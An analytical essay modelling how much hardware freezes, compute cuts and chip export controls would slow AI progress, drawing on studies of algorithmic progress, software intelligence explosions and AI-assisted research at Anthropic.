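Let K be the AI's capability, measured as accumulated effective compute. Let T be the operations available for training each year and S the efficiency of the software. Each year's training adds T × S to K, so the rate of progress is:

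r = T × S ÷ K

Cutting T tenfold immediately makes progress ten times slower, but the rate then partly recovers. Software keeps improving while K barely changes, so S ÷ K rises, and r rises with it until capability and software grow at the same rate.

Software follows the same kind of research equation as in the proportional model:

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β

Here R is research effort and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cutting a team's compute to a tenth divides R by some number m, which is probably less than 10 because the team can drop its least promising experiments first.

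At the same capability K, a company subject to the cut progresses N times more slowly than one whose compute is only frozen.

1. Once the recovery is complete, T × S ÷ K equals the growth rate of software in both companies. K is the same in both, and the cut company has a tenth of the T. To be only N times slower, it must have software 10/N times as efficient.
2. That better software has used up more of the easy ideas, which slows further research by a factor of (10/N)^β. The cut in research effort slows it by m as well, so N = m × (10/N)^β.
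3. Collecting the N terms gives N^(1+β) = m × 10^β, and therefore:

N = (m × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

The model gives sensible results in the extreme cases. If ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), the slowdown is m. If they get harder to find extremely fast, the slowdown approaches the full factor of 10, because better software can't make up for lost hardware.

For a middle case, suppose research effort rises with the square root of compute, so that m = √10, or about 3.2, and let β = 1. Then N is the square root of 31.6, or about 5.6. The company with less compute needs software 1.8 times as efficient as its rival's to reach the same capability. Other values give the following slowdowns.

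| Fall in research effort (m) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model gave a median slowdown of about 6, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of how fast software is improving today. The next most important input is the estimate of how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute, which rests on a poll of AI researchers. With the other inputs at their medians, the slowdown stayed between 5.2 and about 6 whatever level AI had reached when the cut came. In simulations where the cut came two years before AI could fully automate coding, the median fell to about 5.

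The formula also works for cuts of other sizes, if research effort still follows the square root of compute and β is 1. Halving research compute would make progress 1.7 times slower, and a hundredfold cut would make it 32 times slower. Under the formula, progress would stop completely only if research compute fell to zero. Nobody has tested the square-root rule over a hundredfold range.

### Six times slower than what?

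The sixfold figure compares a tenfold cut with a freeze, so it excludes any delay from the freeze itself. If AI would take one year to get from automated coding to superintelligence on frozen hardware, it would take about six years after the cut, with a range of three and a half to eight. If it would take three years on frozen hardware, the cut would add about fifteen years.

The real slowdown could be larger than in the tenfold-cut model, which treats AI progress as a single endless training run. Developers sometimes have to start again from scratch to use a new design, and this takes ten times as long with a tenth of the compute. Progress would also be closer to ten times slower than to six times slower in the first months after the cut, before the recovery.

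However, a cut in compute has to last to slow progress rather than just delay it. In the proportional model, a developer that loses 90% of its compute and then returns to 4-fold annual growth needs about 20 months to get back to where it was. Every later milestone is delayed by roughly the same 20 months.

The models disagree most about the effect of a hardware freeze. In the proportional model, progress nearly stops because only compute drives research. In AI Futures Project's model, better AI systems also do better research, so AI can go from automated coding to superintelligence without any new chips. The tenfold-cut analysis still finds a large slowdown because it gives experiment compute most of the weight in research at that stage. If AI systems doing research needed far fewer experiments than people do, m would be smaller and the cut would delay progress less.

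The proportional model is therefore a better guide to a gradual slowdown in computing growth while people still do most of the research, and the tenfold-cut model is a better guide to a drastic restriction later on. Neither model supports the hope that an ordinary shortage will stop AI. A developer that can't get new chips keeps the ones it already has, so a tenfold cut would require somebody to take working chips away from research, by law or by force.

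To cause a long delay, a slowdown would also have to happen early. A related simulation combined a 90% cut in the leading developer's compute with an attack on the AI supply chain. Superintelligence was delayed by about seven and a half years if the attack came early, but by only about six months if it came shortly before the decisive training run was due to finish.

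## Whether AI that does AI research could progress on fixed hardware

The proportional model and AI Futures Project's model predict different effects from a hardware freeze because they make different assumptions about who does the research. Better software doesn't increase the number of human researchers, but more efficient AI models let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. Those additional AI researchers might then improve the software further, sustaining progress without new hardware.

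### The feedback loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine an AI system that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They argue that soon after the first such system exists, its developer could run orders of magnitude more copies of it than there are leading human researchers, which would immediately speed up progress.

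Even if AI progress continued on fixed hardware, it might not keep accelerating. Better software adds to the research workforce, but researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. A software intelligence explosion would require each doubling of research effort to more than double software efficiency.

Suppose AI does all the research, research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

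| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | About 1,000 years |

With a return of 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before. The workforce also doubles each time, so the next doubling comes sooner. With a return of 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, so even with twice the workforce it takes twice as long.

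With a return of 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within three and a half years, which is impossible. At some point the improvements would run out, or the months it takes to train each new model would limit the speed of progress.

### Is the return above one?

Eth and Davidson think AI that does AI research could probably progress on fixed hardware. They compared how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of researchers working on it grew. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a system of a given accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Across several areas, software seems to have improved faster than the research workforce grew.

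This comparison is flawed because it counts the researchers but not their chips. Experiment compute was also growing, and if it contributed to the gains, total effort grew by more than the comparison assumes and the return is lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts both inputs. It takes research staff, experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency all to be roughly tripling each year, which gives a return of one. Whitfill and colleagues' figure for OpenAI is similar, at 0.95, although they treat experiment compute as the only input.

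These results depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency rises 10-fold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, and inputs still triple, the return is about 2.1. At 2-fold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it is about 0.6. The data are therefore compatible with both a rapid explosion and one that fizzles out.

### How far researchers can replace chips

Even a high return doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the example assumes that research effort grows with the number of AI researchers alone. But researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, so a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Davidson considers this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion and answers it at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

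Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Davidson gives the two inputs equal weight:

speed of software progress = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. When ρ is below zero, each limits how much the other can contribute. In that case, if K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the L term shrinks towards zero, and the speed can't rise above 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

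| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour and the same chips | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 4.9× | 6× |
| −0.2 | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 32× | No limit |

So the dispute can depend on a small difference in one number. Researchers at Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, and concluded that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson reports that estimates from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies maximum speeds of about 2 to 100 times today's. These are starting speeds, and with compute fixed, progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

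Davidson replies, in part, that economists' estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would make progress six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Substitution also tends to be easier in the long run, once firms have reorganised production around whatever is plentiful, and AI researchers who think fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

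Davidson also argues that developers with a fixed number of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't reduce the compute those need. Davidson points out that over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of experiments anyone could run at close to the largest size therefore fell, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

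That is a good answer to the claim that researchers need near-frontier experiments, but it's weaker as evidence about a freeze, because total experiment compute grew throughout that decade. Davidson's other main argument is that a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible, given everything a vast AI workforce could optimise. Davidson acknowledges that this is a judgement a sceptic can reject.

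Davidson concludes that ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would hardly limit an explosion at first but could well limit it later. Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion, defined as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Nobody has a good measurement of ρ for AI research. The one attempt that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, was inconclusive.

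### Algorithms that need large scale

Hardware could also limit the loop at the other end, after AI has found the better algorithms. Some methods are worth little in small models and a lot in large ones, as measurements of past progress suggest. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100 and A is 50, capability is 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further, even to 1,000, has no effect until the developer gets more compute. In this model, an AI researcher on fixed hardware could keep finding better algorithms, but they would stop increasing capability once A reached T.

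Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a freeze would work this way. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to be able to do them. If they could get no more chips, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do. That might take a while, and no frontier company has had to try.

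Another problem is that AI is better at some parts of research than others. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, optimising it can at most double that share. If training depends on two processes that cost the same, making one free only halves the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves whatever it is good at and then stalls on the rest.

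A METR experiment looks like a small version of this. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors, whose labour cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% speedup, ran out of ideas much more slowly. METR published the result in July 2026, so newer agents may do better.

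### Power and the time between models

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes AI self-improvement with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. Each gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle if the number is above 1, but the effect of each gain dies away if it is below 1.

The length of the cycle then limits the speed of progress. If the reproduction number is 2 and an improvement takes six months to produce a better AI researcher, the effect of a gain can at most double every six months, however many researchers are at work. Progress would still be fast, but it would not happen overnight.

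Burtsev also models a shortage of chips and electricity, in which software can advance as before but developers can use a capability only if they have the infrastructure to run it. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, that capacity grows about 28% a year, and that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take about 12 years without a shortage.

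| Capacity when software reaches human level, relative to what human-level AI needs | Delay to human-level AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | None | None |
| 2 times | None | About 4 years |
| 0.75 times | About 1 year | About 8 years |

(The delays follow from Burtsev's formulas and are as illustrative as the inputs.)

If capacity stopped growing, even an eightfold increase would fall short of the hundredfold increase that superintelligence needs, and AI would never reach it. This result depends on assuming that the requirement is fixed, so it doesn't by itself show that a hardware halt would work. If AI researchers found ways to run the same capability on a tenth of the compute, the result would change.

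AI can make a hardware limit less effective even without an intelligence explosion. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but feedback still shortens the time to human-level AI from 24 years to 21, and to superintelligence from 96 years to 74.

### What has happened at Anthropic

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's help. This is the best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. According to the assessment quoted by thezvi, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

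METR has doubts about its own index, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

People still direct the work. The Indian Express reports that the speedup comes mostly from researchers using AI as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic whose response Chan and Huamani reproduce, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Staff who used the company's best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives this figure little weight because it comes from quick answers to informal polls, and because making each person more productive doesn't speed up the company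 by the same amount. But even if the true figure were half that, the company would have sped up much less than its staff, which suggests that something other than labour is limiting its progress.

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal work records and found that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In over 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborated, which means it did large portions under close direction. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

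The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but the measure tracks who did the work without weighting it by importance. AI could do most of a company's routine engineering while people still made the few decisions that determine how good the next model is.

Anthropic declared in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. This was a forecast based on expected future models and the company's overall pace, not a new measurement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

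### Would the speedup survive a freeze?

METR's finding weakens the case for relying on a hardware limit, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that hardware used to grow 4-fold a year and algorithms improved 3-fold, for a 12-fold yearly gain in effective compute. Doubling that exponential rate would make the gain 144-fold. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, so hardware would still account for 4-fold and algorithms would now have to be improving 36-fold a year. If algorithms kept improving at that rate after a hardware freeze, AI would progress faster than it did a year or two ago, when hardware was growing.

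However, there is no evidence that AI systems doing research would sustain this progress on fixed hardware. Anthropic's hardware was growing throughout the period METR studied, and the AI systems doing research also use hardware. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months. In a freeze, a company could give its agents more chips only by taking them from experiments, training or customers.

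METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would become a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months. This forecast is for a company that can keep buying chips, and METR isn't confident in it, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Burtsev shows that fast progress can occur without self-amplification, and that a process that has just begun to amplify itself may look ordinary at first, so we can't tell from the speed of recent progress whether the loop of AI improving AI would sustain itself.

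Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI research could keep accelerating on fixed hardware. In Epoch AI's data, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes roughly 15% more effective compute. If the return to research is one, each point must make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. In a survey from the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Spread over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, that is about 9% a point. This is below the 15% needed, so on these numbers acceleration would fade without more chips or people.

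The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, which strengthens the conclusion. But the return of one is also doubtful. With Epoch AI's 10-fold estimate of algorithmic progress, the gain needed falls to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also think the benefit per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

A company could learn much more by randomly varying how much labour and experiment compute each of its research teams gets, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of human labour.

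### Before automation and after

The timing of a hardware limit matters a great deal even if the sceptics are right that there will be no explosion. In the proportional model, three successive 3.5-fold improvements in algorithms take 33 years on frozen hardware if people do the research. Suppose instead that AI has automated research before the freeze, and that the developer has 1,000 times as much research labour.

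| Research on frozen hardware | First 3.5-fold improvement | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's labour | 2 years | 7 years | 24 years | 33 years |
| 1,000 times the labour, ρ = −0.4 | 5 months | 17 months | 5 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 times the labour, ρ = −0.2 | 2 months | 8 months | 2 years | 3 years |

Epoch AI's researchers used the value of −0.4 to argue against an explosion. They may well be right that progress would fizzle out, since each improvement still takes longer than the last. But a freeze would give the world far less time than it would if humans did the research. The table may understate how much time a freeze would give, because running so many AI researchers would use up chips that they need for experiments.

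Once AI does the research, stopping new supplies of chips would achieve less, but taking away existing chips would remain a powerful measure. If a government took 90% of a company's chips today, the company would lose most of its experiments but keep its human researchers. After automation, the same cut would remove most of the researchers too. Rules that single out models by their training compute would also weaken. Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would soon make them outdated, and that regulators would need to monitor the research and the models inside the companies.

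Research is being automated gradually, and some of the change has already happened. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's figures and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. He thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. His dates could easily be too early, because the remaining work includes the parts that are hardest for AI. But if they are off by only a year or two, a chip shortage that begins around 2029 would come after AI had taken over most of the research.

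## How far better algorithms have made up for limited hardware

In a hardware freeze, AI could improve only through better algorithms, whether people or AI systems found them. Algorithms have improved quickly, but researchers also had more chips almost every year. If researchers needed the added chips to find better algorithms or benefit from them, a freeze would slow algorithmic progress too.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

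Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute old and new methods need to reach the same performance. If the old method takes 10^24 operations and the new one takes 10^23, the new method is ten times as efficient. Retraining old designs at modern scale would be very expensive, so most estimates come from statistical analysis of existing models. Estimates of the efficiency gain range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, mainly because they measure different things.

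| What the estimate measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Pretraining compute needed to predict text equally well | About 3-fold |
| Training compute needed for equal scores across many benchmarks | About 6-fold |
| Least training compute needed to match a score that another model has already reached | 16- to 60-fold |
| Cost of running a model that reaches a given score | 13-fold |

The 3-fold estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of language models. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, their estimate of the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold. This may be too high, because models with better methods also tended to have more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Whitfill argues that correcting for this could reduce the total by about a factor of ten, leaving a gain of roughly 2-fold a year.

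The same estimate leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining, which has become a large part of their work. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Yet Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and other colleagues used benchmark scores to estimate algorithmic progress at about 6-fold a year.

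The 16- to 60-fold estimate, also from December 2025, measures how quickly developers catch up with an existing model. For each of about a dozen levels of ability, the analysis tracked the smallest training run that had reached it so far. The median rate of improvement across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. A critic objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms. Removing both lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, and the critic conceded the point.

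The estimate is still very uncertain. Rates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The analysis's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Catching up is also easier than leading. A follower knows that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods and can train a small model on a larger one's answers. This helps explain why small models match the abilities of larger ones so quickly. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. But if the leaders stopped, followers would soon catch up and lose these advantages, so the catch-up rate is a poor guide to how fast the frontier would move in a freeze.

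Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculates from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games that the cost of running AI has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare two OpenAI models that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science. The first cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later the second cost 0.04 cents.

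Only part of this is algorithmic progress. By Epoch AI's figure, AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, which would account for 1.5-fold of the 13-fold and leave about 9-fold for better algorithms, smaller models and thinner profit margins. Competition probably lowers prices most soon after a model first reaches a given score. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese report on the same research, gives an average price fall of 66% a quarter at that point but only 32% two years later, equivalent to 75-fold and 5-fold a year. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

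Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold progress a year at the frontier still seems reasonable, though none of these estimates narrows its wide range much.

### Training runs under 10^26 operations

In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that algorithms have mattered even more than outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, released its figures for pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and he credited rapid algorithmic progress.

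The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's pretraining loss stayed at 0.279 for three models between June 2024 and February 2025. It fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and was 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225. Kaplan wrote that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on one model, even if it did nothing to limit its own pace.

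Many estimates of algorithmic progress may be too low because they overstate how much training compute has grown. Suppose a developer's effective compute grew 50-fold in a year. If outsiders believe its training compute grew 5-fold, they will credit algorithms with a 10-fold gain. If training compute only doubled, algorithms contributed a 25-fold gain.

However, Kaplan refers only to "most Claude models", so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 10^26 operations, as another forum user points out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. It's also unclear how much of the fall in loss will turn into useful ability. Radar Digital reports that METR estimates OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, with no equivalent acceleration in its models' capabilities.

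A company may need a lot of hardware even if its training runs are small. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, reinforcement learning and the production of artificial training data all use so much of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic may have needed much of that hardware to discover how to train good models with little compute.

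Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, similarly argues that more compute caused much of the recent speedup at Anthropic that METR attributed mostly to AI itself. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to buy them more compute for their experiments. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of the speedup from 80% to under half. Anthropic doesn't publish how much compute its researchers use, so Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentive to buy more.

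Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, halving research compute would slow software progress by about 27%, so a chip shortage would hurt algorithmic progress without coming close to stopping it.

### How much hardware a discovery takes

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined how much hardware researchers had used to develop better methods. It concluded that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The conclusion was inconvenient for Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks it is probably worth giving up some speed in AI progress for safety.

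Barnett started with Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, two strong open models whose developers had described their training in detail. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in these models or their predecessors, found the paper that introduced each one, and added up the operations used to train every model its authors had trained. Where possible, Barnett also recorded the speed of the hardware used.

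Some of the most important methods took little computation to develop. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model. But even short tests could require a lot of hardware. Those for ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about fifty H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022.

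Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. About half would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible with only eight H100s, which fit in one server.

These caps would become more restrictive over time if they stayed fixed. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the number needed grew 2.53-fold a year (95% range 1.86 to 3.38), or tenfold about every two and a half years. The hardware used for them grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Both rates exceed the roughly 1.3-fold annual improvement in performance per dollar that Barnett cites, so researchers must also have been spending more. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels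 might slow algorithmic progress, though they would still be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

Barnett's method undercounts the compute used to develop better algorithms. Papers usually describe the experiments that worked, so the method misses failed attempts. It also omits the earlier research that led to each algorithm and later tests of whether it still helps in much larger models. The list leaves out unpublished methods from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all work on post-training. Reinforcement learning now uses far more compute than it did when Barnett wrote, so post-training methods may take more compute to develop than the ones on the list.

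On the other hand, researchers weren't trying to save compute. Under a cap, they could run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones sooner or leave their chips running for longer. Some innovations that appear to exceed a cap would therefore still have been possible.

The larger problem is that Barnett counts every innovation equally. Losing half of the innovations could erase almost none of the progress or nearly all of it, depending on which half is lost.

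### How much hardware it takes to benefit

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures how much compute individual innovations save. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues took a small, modern Transformer, replaced its components with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than 2-fold. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to a Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold improvement over older networks, but using all the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold because their benefits partly overlapped.

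That is a tiny part of the 22,000-fold improvement Ho and colleagues had estimated. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold improvement at this scale, even after adding generous figures from other research for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better training data.

They therefore tested whether some methods are worth more in bigger models. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, at sizes from about 1.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to between 20 and 29 million. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy level of text prediction to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend gives an advantage of about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017. For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the numbers are:

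| Improvement | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements worth about the same at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and both depend on the size of the training run. A run of only 10^16 operations would have gained about 20-fold in all.

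The second row shows that a shortage of compute can also hide a discovery. In 2020 a study led by Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. A 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow together. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small models used in the 2020 study. The two approaches work about equally well in small models, so without larger training runs researchers would have had little reason to notice the mistake.

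Gundlach and colleagues also show how a growing efficiency figure can exaggerate progress. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any size. Its advantage over an LSTM grows about 63% a year even though the method stays the same, only because developers keep training larger models. That growth would stop if training compute stopped growing.

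These results rest on a large extrapolation. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the trend could greatly change the estimate for 2023. The 3,360-fold total is therefore much less certain than it looks, although the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues altered the difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends by 25% in either direction. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study stops in 2023, before most of the progress in reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown whether those newer gains depend on scale in the same way.

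### How the two findings fit together

Barnett thinks that compute caps alone wouldn't slow algorithmic progress much, while Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on scaling could slow it substantially. Their evidence conflicts less than their conclusions do, because Barnett measured how much compute it takes to find a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much using one helps.

The Transformer fits both accounts. Researchers developed it with about 4 × 10^19 operations, far less than either of Barnett's caps would have allowed, but most of its benefit came later, when other developers used it in models that took hundreds of times as much compute. A strict cap in 2017 would have allowed the discovery but prevented most of the benefit.

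The numbers from Gundlach and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much a hardware freeze might slow progress. The developer who stayed at 10^16 operations made a 20-fold gain over eleven years, or about 31% a year, while developers whose training runs kept growing gained 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the first developer progressed about 37% as fast. At that pace, AI in the earlier worked example would take about 17 years to become dangerous, instead of 6.3.

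I think this is too optimistic about a freeze, because 10^16 operations is a tiny amount. A developer limited to 10^26 has ten billion times as much and can already use methods that only work at large scale. A single discovery could also undo much of the delay. Even at 2017 scale, the Transformer improved efficiency about 77-fold, which equals four years of progress at 3-fold a year. Nobody knows whether another discovery of that size exists, but a freeze would give thousands of researchers a strong reason to look for one.

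Under a hardware freeze, developers would keep the algorithmic gains that already depend on large training runs and lose only further growth. If governments instead cut the size of training runs a thousandfold, developers would also lose some of the value of their existing algorithms. A Transformer would still beat an LSTM, but by less. Gundlach and colleagues' findings therefore support a deep cut more strongly than a freeze.

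### What chip controls have done to China

US export controls are the closest thing to a test of what happens when developers can't get enough chips. In October 2022, the US government banned sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of some equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The government banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023.

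DeepSeek had already obtained H800s, and in December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which was competitive with leading American models. The company reported training it on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The final training run cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's engineers partly made up for the slow connections between chips by writing software that kept the chips calculating while data moved.

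DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a company can use limited hardware very efficiently. It is weaker evidence that scarcity produces better algorithms, though people often cite it as proof, because DeepSeek didn't have to invent most of the methods it used. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for the model, DeepSeek had developed only five, and Barnett thinks even this overstates the company's share because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a small cluster by American standards but 256 times as many chips as Barnett's strictest cap would allow.

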